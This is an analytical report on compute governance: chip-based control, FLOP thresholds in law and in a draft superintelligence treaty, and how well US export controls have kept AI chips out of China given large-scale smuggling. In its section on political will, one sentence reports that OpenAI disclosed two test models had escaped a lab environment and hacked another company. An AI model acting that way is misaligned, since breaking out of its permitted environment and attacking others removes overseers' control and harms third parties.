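# Whether compute governance can work in practice, and how it could fail

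## What is compute governance, and what must hold for it to work?

Compute governance is the control of artificial intelligence through the computing power it depends on. "Compute" means both this computing power and the chips that supply it. To train a modern AI model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes the same kind of chip. A government that can decide who gets the chips, or what their owners do with them, has some say over which AI systems anyone can build.

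Governments already govern compute in modest ways. The European Union and California decide which developers have extra duties based on how much compute went into training a model, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Proposals go much further, up to a worldwide ban on large training runs with inspectors inside data centres. Whether such a ban would work depends on facts about chips and training, and on how people who don't want to comply respond.

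### Why chips?

The standard case for using chips as the point of control comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists the inputs to a model as data, algorithms and compute, plus the skilled people who combine them. Data and algorithms are information, and once someone publishes them, copies cost almost nothing. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips, which are physical objects, have four useful properties.

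Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips together, which require a large building and a lot of electricity and cooling. Only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, according to an estimate the paper cites. Chips are also excludable because whoever holds one can keep everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip busy with one job also cannot do another at the same time. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth.

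The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated, so a regulator who wants to know where new chips are going has few factories to watch. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

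Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They give no other input a "high" on any of them, and they rate the trained model "low" on detectability and quantifiability, which is one reason to intervene before the model exists. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the contrast with software is hard to dispute. Regulating chips could also be narrow enough to leave out phones and laptops. The researchers estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

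Some of these properties are less reliable than others, though. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models its owners train there, as the paper acknowledges, and some sites could be hidden underground or inside other industrial plants. Concentration may also not last. Cutting a country off from foreign chips gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would remove the bottleneck if it succeeded.

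### How to measure a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Four numbers give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is how fast the chip could compute if it never waited. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is less than one because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

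Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The run in the example uses 21.6 million chip-hours and would cost around $120 million at the price they assumed in early 2024, about $5.60 per chip-hour.

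An outsider may be able to learn the number of chips and the dates. Utilisation is harder to see, but the example comes to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%, a difference of less than a factor of two. This matters little when the thresholds in law and in the proposals are mostly a factor of ten apart.

Whoever drafts the rule needs to take more care with number formats. Many chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer could halve or double a count by choosing the convention. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents.

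### Regimes by ambition

The mildest rules use training compute to determine which models they cover. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four existing systems above that threshold in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies have further duties.

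A 2023 US executive order also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. It required reports on data centres too, if they could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these rules forbids a training run. If a developer miscounts its compute, the regulator misses some information but can later enforce the duty to file a correct report, so a fairly crude threshold can work.

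Export controls are stronger because they withhold the hardware. The US controls on sales to China cover the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. Whether a seller may ship a chip depends on the chip's performance, so nobody needs to know what the buyer would train with it. But the controls rely on chips staying where the seller sent them, and smuggling has been a problem since the controls began.

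A newer idea is to limit how AI companies use the compute they already own. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not, and publish the split after an independent audit. A rule would then lower the share used for capabilities research, which is 64% in their example. They roughly estimate that with a 15% cap from January 2027, AI systems would begin rapidly speeding up their own development a year later than they otherwise would. They think a year is most likely not enough.

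Unlike a limit on the size of single runs, this design also covers the many small experiments behind better algorithms. But the stock of chips is growing, so a fixed share of it grows too. Larsen and Dean intend the year to provide time to arrange something more durable. One candidate they name is the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

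*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most fully specified of the ambitious regimes, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with articles, definitions and deadlines. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which is not neutral on the matter. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Abecassis has said the institute is calling for "an immediate and decisive halt" to pushing the frontier of general AI. The numbers in the treaty follow from this view of the risk.

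The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit the training code, the data and a FLOP estimate in advance, and may start only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medicine.

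A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of them are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using these open-weight models, but they think a coalition could prevent people from substantially improving them.

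This ceiling is low enough that the treaty would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a buffer, because better algorithms will make a training run of any given size more capable over time. They call all their figures best guesses.

A FLOP limit would do little if people could train unobserved, so the treaty also limits unobserved hardware. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must move to a declared facility, open to inspection, within 120 days. By the same deadline, each government must submit a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip stays on the register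 until someone certifies its destruction. The treaty also forbids splitting a cluster to get under the limit or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

The formula for training compute relates the two limits. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold at 40% utilisation, on the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example and on the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored.

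| Training compute | What it triggers | On 10,000 H100s | On 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: prior approval and monitoring | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models | 7 hours | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on training | 3 days | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: additional duties | 29 days | 50 years |
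| 10²⁶ FLOP | California SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 293 days | 500 years |

(Scher and colleagues say "around one week" where the table has 18 days. Their figure fits chips that run at close to full 16-bit speed.)

So a person with 16 chips could break the ban, but it would take five years, and the hardware limit is meant to make violations that slow. The registration threshold is also more than 6,000 times lower than the one in the US order of 2023. A regulator who needs to know about clusters of 100,000 chips can contact a handful of well-known companies, but finding every cluster of 17 takes customs officers, police and intelligence agencies, and the treaty assigns them that job.

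### What an ambitious regime needs

A regime of this kind works only if several things are true of the world. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the most systematic account of them, by asking how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. His analysis comes down to four conditions:

1. Authorities can find and count the chips, both those already sold and those still to come.
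2. Authorities can check what the chips are doing.
3. Training a dangerous model takes a large cluster, of the kind that authorities monitor.
4. Models trained with less compute than the threshold are not dangerous.

Barnett also works at MIRI and co-authored the treaty, so he is not an independent judge of it. His institute would welcome his conclusion that governments should act soon. The conditions are less suspect, since they amount to a list of ways the institute's own plan could fail. Sastry and colleagues, most of whom worked outside MIRI, had named similar conditions two years earlier. They wrote that compute governance is more effective when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre.

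The success of a chip count depends on the absolute number of chips missing. A government might register 99% of its stock and still fail if the last 1% is enough for a forbidden run. By the formula, about 80 H100s, worth some $2.5 million, would reach the treaty's ban if they ran for a year at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect danger, so a first breach of this size would violate the treaty but probably not cause a disaster. A hidden project would need around 2,500 chips to repeat the example's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run within a year. How many missing chips a regime can tolerate therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous run needs, which nobody knows.

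Inspectors need to check how chips are used because the treaty permits inference on existing models, and the same chips can also be used for training. If inspectors cannot tell the two apart, or if a rival suspects that they have been deceived, Barnett sees two options. States could let each other see everything that runs on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Either option would preserve the ban, but states would have to give up much more, and under the second they would lose all the economic value of the chips.

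The last two conditions are easy to confuse. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and engineers learn to spread the run over thousands of small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. The FLOP threshold is still right, but there is no large cluster to monitor. If a better algorithm instead produces the same model from 10²³ FLOP, the threshold is too high, and even perfect monitoring of every large cluster would not help.

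Research can produce either result, and the compute needed for a given capability has been falling every year. The treaty therefore restricts some AI research as well as training, a step the proposal calls controversial and "normally a bad idea".

No one can confirm in advance that models below the threshold are safe, either. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

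Barnett also sorts the failures by how hard they would be to undo. He thinks governments could recover from cheating on chip monitoring, would struggle to track down hardware that had already spread, and could almost never reverse algorithmic progress. This is one researcher's classification, but the ordering seems right, because a government can send more inspectors or buy back chips but cannot make people forget a published method.

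Less ambitious regimes have less demanding requirements. A reporting duty can work tolerably well if most large companies are honest. Export controls depend on chips staying where they were sold, but can do some good even if a fraction is diverted. Barnett says his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance. A ban on superintelligence has stricter requirements because its proponents think that a single superintelligence built anywhere would be a global catastrophe.

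Evasion and leakage are two ways compute governance can fail. Evasion is deliberate action to avoid a rule, either by breaking it or by staying just outside its wording. Smuggling controlled chips into China is the clearest example. Leakage is the result when compute or capability ends up outside the regime's reach, whether legally or illegally. For example, a Chinese firm that cannot import a chip may rent time on the same chip in another country's data centre. Where the rules allow this, compute has leaked although nobody broke a law. Smuggling also causes leakage, because the chips end up outside the regime's reach.

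Target mismatch is a gap between the quantity a rule limits and the capability it is meant to limit. Sastry and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 reached superhuman performance at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10²³ FLOP. AlphaFold 2 is benign, but a model trained with similar compute that was good at designing pathogens would fall a factor of a hundred below the EU's threshold, without its developer evading the rule. The US order's separate threshold for biological models was a patch for this problem.

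### What "given political will" assumes

Asking whether compute governance could work "given political will" sets aside the large question of whether governments will ever want it. Barnett asks whether major governments would still have the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

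The question has since become less hypothetical. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements about the letter.

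The letter shows that people who build these systems want the option of slowing down, but not that any government does. Its signatories stop short of asking for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and their request does not mention chips. They do say that the tools for pacing development across the whole frontier do not exist today.

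The assumption of political will is that the leading governments, in practice the United States and China, want the regime, will pay for it, and will press others to join. It does not cover anyone else. A third country may stockpile chips, a reseller may care only about its profit, and a researcher whose work becomes illegal may move abroad. The treaty's defenders at MIRI argue that it can succeed without every country joining, provided that the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. Their argument assumes that the chip supply chain will stay concentrated.

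Political will does not imply trust either. Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they count secret projects run by member states among the main threats to the treaty, alongside countries that never join. A government may sincerely want the race to stop and still keep a few thousand chips in a military data centre, in case its rival is doing the same. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for getting past this problem. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

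## How well have export controls kept AI chips out of China?

By the end of 2025, China probably held a little under a tenth of the world's AI compute, and smugglers had probably brought in about a third of that. These rough figures follow from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They help explain why some people consider four years of US export controls a failure, while others think the policy worked fairly well despite poor enforcement.

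### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, the US government barred exports to China of all chips above certain performance limits. It had already restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and sales to certain companies, such as Huawei. A Reuters explainer, published by Business Standard as *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*, described the new rule as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China.

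Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, modified versions of its A100 and H100 that fell just short of the limits. Chinese companies could legally import them for another year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, estimates that the modifications reduced computing performance by only 10 to 30%. DeepSeek developed its R1 model on H800s that it bought while they were still legal to import.

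The Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover the A800 and H800. It also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Nvidia then designed the H20. An H100 is between 3.3 and 6.7 times as fast as an H20, depending on the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. But the H20 was better than most of what Chinese factories could make in volume. By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI equates to about 220,000 H100s.

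In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It let sales resume in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. A Biden-era rule that would have required licences worldwide never took effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence until November 2026, and rent them out to Chinese customers.

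In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking a 25% fee. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so this decision undid much of what the 2022 rule was meant to do. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports Trump's argument that the sales would keep US firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese-made chips.

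The A800, H800 and H20 show that a seller can design chips to fit just under a fixed performance limit. In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, proposed instead keeping the limit just above the performance of the chips that Chinese factories can make in quantity. A chip designed to fit under that limit would give China little it didn't already have, but the limit would have to rise whenever Huawei's chips improved.

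### How smugglers move the chips

Smugglers mostly move AI chips inside complete servers, through companies that look legitimate. Grunewald and Fist retell one case from The Information, a technology news site. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any visiting Nvidia staff would find the chips where they were supposed to be. The chips went to China some weeks later. Setting up a shell company can take hours and cost a few thousand dollars, but an investigator may need years to expose it.

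The US Justice Department has filed about six smuggling cases. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation, the businessman Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors charged two more men, alleging that workers at US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. The Wire China reported in March 2026 that both men had pleaded not guilty and that the ring had sought to smuggle around 7,000 chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

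The Super Micro case involves far more money, and most of the case has yet to come to trial. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the Californian server maker, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

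The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, though news reports often treat all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, but they give no figure for other periods. They also say that most of what the company ordered went to China.

Inspections did not stop the scheme. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not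 guilty, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. GZERO Media values the 74 servers at roughly $40 million. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold about 600 chips. In October 2026, US agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), he is charged with sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries. No court has ruled on either set of allegations.

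Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest suspected source of chips diverted to China after the Super Micro case. It faces no charges and denies wrongdoing. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued the company's data centres and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, or there may be an innocent explanation. US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation, and Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

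Smugglers can face up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a judge in California sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). The potential profits are large. One reseller in Epoch AI's collection of cases sold about $50 million worth of servers for $103 million.

### How many chips reached China

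Public documents alone reveal very few restricted chips reaching China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents and trade data mention explicitly.

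Estimating the total number of banned chips sold in China requires extrapolation. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist used press reports to estimate how many vendors in China sell banned chips and how many each sells per year. Their median estimate is 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because both inputs are so uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the model allows for 38 to 150 vendors selling 204 to 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

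Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers warn that the data is patchy and some listings are probably fake. In 2023 they had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their central guess rose about tenfold once journalists began to find large sales.

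Epoch AI's study estimates chip smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. One estimate is based on resale inside China and borrows heavily from the CNAS model. The other is based on diversion, meaning chips that left the legitimate supply chain. For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

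Readers can roughly reproduce the diversion estimate by hand. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of the 282,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two unresolved cases supply about 90% of the evidence. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges, adding the 30,000 from other cases, and cutting the total by a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all diversion, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the true total is around 600,000. If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is 190,000.

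Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, and there is little evidence about it. Epoch AI based its central guess partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The full model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

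In autumn 2026, US officials also told Bloomberg that smugglers had already brought at least 115,000 restricted chips into China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That number was originally how many restricted chips Chinese companies planned to install in some three dozen data centres in the western deserts, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. The officials apparently believe that smuggling has caught up with those plans, but they have not published how they arrived at their figure.

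| Source | Period | Quantity | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips | Purchase records of Chinese universities and institutes |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Press reports, number of vendors |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips (66,000 to 440,000) | Indictments, press reports, number of vendors |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Same |
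| US officials, through Bloomberg | Up to autumn 2026 | At least 115,000 chips | Unpublished |

The two research estimates are close when compared for the same year and in the same unit. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, and Grunewald and Fist estimate 140,000. Epoch AI's headline figure is nearly five times theirs because it adds 2025, when the temporary ban on H20s drove buyers to smugglers, and because it converts newer chips into H100-equivalents. Many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each of which counts as about two H100s. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because half of Epoch AI's model is based on the CNAS one and both rely on many of the same newspaper investigations.

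### Legal sales

Smuggling probably gave China more compute than legal imports of the H20, the main chip Nvidia could legally sell there in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute up to the end of 2025 is three times its figure for legal H20 imports.

The H200 could have reversed this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved licences to ship 879,000 Nvidia H200s and equivalent AMD MI325Xs to China, out of 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports these figures, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,000 chips, China would have gained more compute than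 Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

Nvidia has shipped almost no H200 chips to China. It had planned a first shipment of 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February 2026, but on 24 February a Commerce official told Congress that it had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Reuters found that about ten companies had permission to buy the chips but none had received any. In July, another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

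It is unclear why so few arrived. Nvidia has described the licence conditions as strict, and the Chinese government may also have discouraged buyers, as it did with the H20. Counting the 879,000 as exports would exaggerate how far the United States has opened the market. The number of chips smuggled in during 2026 is also unknown, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

### Did the controls work?

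The controls failed if their aim was to keep advanced chips out of China. Compute equal to 660,000 H100s would fill 66 clusters of 10,000, each of which can train a model past the EU's threshold in a month. An industry analyst told AFP in December 2026 that Chinese developers "were still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models" (Gulf News, *Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled abroad amid rising scrutiny over Chinese access*). Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 arrived within weeks and cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States.

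The controls look more effective when compared with the amount of compute China would otherwise have had. All the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, spread across many buyers, added up to roughly what one US company, xAI, owned at the time. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In December 2025 a group of Democratic senators cited a more recent DeepSeek statement that lack of access to advanced US chips was its "single biggest impediment" to competing, according to Lokmat Times' *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025). DeepSeek has a motive to complain because it would benefit if the bans ended, but it would be strange for it to say publicly that it is short of chips if it could easily get them.

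Black-market prices also help show whether the controls work, because buyers would not pay extra for smuggled chips if they could get equally good ones legally. In the two cases where Epoch AI has both the reseller's and the manufacturer's price, the resellers charged 28% and 106% more. These mark-ups fit poorly with what Grunewald and Fist found, and two sales are weak evidence. A rich company could afford even the higher mark-up, so the controls probably slowed Chinese laboratories more by limiting how many chips they could get than by raising the price.

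According to Grunewald and Fist, DeepSeek trained its strong R1 model on H800s, which were legal when the company bought them and nearly as good as the chips its American rivals had. R1 is therefore evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn. People who think the controls failed often cite R1 because the rules were supposed to hold DeepSeek back, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a laboratory cannot get such chips. By mid-2025, the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one that China could import legally.

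Nvidia has opposed the controls, which cost it sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that they shield Chinese chipmakers from American competition and push them to improve, whereas selling chips to China would keep it dependent on US technology. The main evidence on this, Huawei's progress, is mixed. Moolenaar argued in December 2025 that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had illegally obtained through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He said Huawei's next chip would be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories. But in September 2026 Huawei said that its next generation of chips would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

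It's hard to say how much of this the controls caused. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but the Chinese government also restricted the H20 when Washington was willing to allow its sale, so Beijing evidently wants a domestic industry even without the controls.

Nvidia has changed its position on smuggling. For years it maintained that there was no evidence its chips were being diverted, and in 2025 it dismissed warnings from the AI company Anthropic as "tall tales", PC Gamer reported. It also argued that smuggled chips were of little use in a data centre because it would not support or repair them. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He attributed this to a vast supply chain with "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and the final customer, according to the Los Angeles Times'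 *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He maintains that Nvidia never knowingly diverted chips and that it has no proof Megaspeed did.

Nvidia's ignorance may be genuine, but US law also encourages it. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so a company that asks its customers few questions runs less legal risk than one that asks many. Some of the warning signs were easy to see. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reports that the alleged buyer of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers was OBON, a Bangkok firm that US officials say lacked the data-centre space to run them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America and no "red flag".

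The controls probably left Chinese laboratories with much less compute than they wanted, even though the rules had large gaps for most of the period. A well-funded Chinese company could still assemble a large cluster if it was willing to buy from smugglers. It is harder to tell how much the controls slowed Chinese AI, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them, and because the estimates of smuggling leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

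### How much would political will change?

The United States never tried to enforce these controls as strictly as it could have. It let Nvidia sell near-equivalents of the banned chips for a year, allowed licence-free sales to Singapore and its neighbours until November 2026, and gave the agency in charge few investigators. A more determined government could have closed the biggest routes much sooner. Most of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's data passed through two companies, each with orders worth billions of dollars. A regulator who compared such orders with the buyers' electricity supply and floor space would have had good reason to ask questions.

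The Chinese government's position matters even more. Selling smuggled Nvidia chips is legal in China and US investigators can do little there, so once a chip crosses the border, the buyer can use it openly. Public universities even record their purchases. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, China would be a member and its own police would look for undeclared chips. Smuggling would almost certainly be harder if both governments opposed it, so four years of smuggling that only the US opposed are poor evidence of how much would occur under such a treaty.

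On the other hand, a ban on dangerous training runs can tolerate far less leakage than an export control. If full enforcement by both countries had stopped 99% of the smuggling in Epoch AI's central estimate, the remaining 1% would still be 6,600 H100-equivalents, more than twice what a hidden project would need to repeat a GPT-4-sized run within a year. Those chips would at first be spread among many holders, and somebody would have to gather and power them without attracting attention. But the export controls give no reason to expect that enforcement alone would keep the number of missing chips in the hundreds.

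The Super Micro case is also a warning for any regime that relies on inspectors. If the allegations are true, a company's own auditors counted 2,107 servers and approved them, although the real ones were in China. Treaty inspectors would have to switch on the machines and identify the chips inside, without relying on the buyer or the seller to tell them where to look.

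## Can the rules reach computing power rented in other countries?

A customer can rent chips in another country, upload code and data over a network, and download the trained model, while the chips stay where the seller shipped them. Until November 2026, US export controls mostly dealt with where chips went and who received them. A Chinese company could therefore use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling any, and checking the serial number of every chip in the data center would not have revealed a violation.

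### Who uses the chips in Johor?

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore and the country's main data-centre hub, is the usual example of computing power rented abroad. Chinese companies leased time on advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, where the chips could legally operate, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Malaysia had 55 data centres running and had approved another 62.

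US law allowed this because renting out a chip did not count as exporting it. The Commerce Department had advised that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes this advice and describes it as widely cited.

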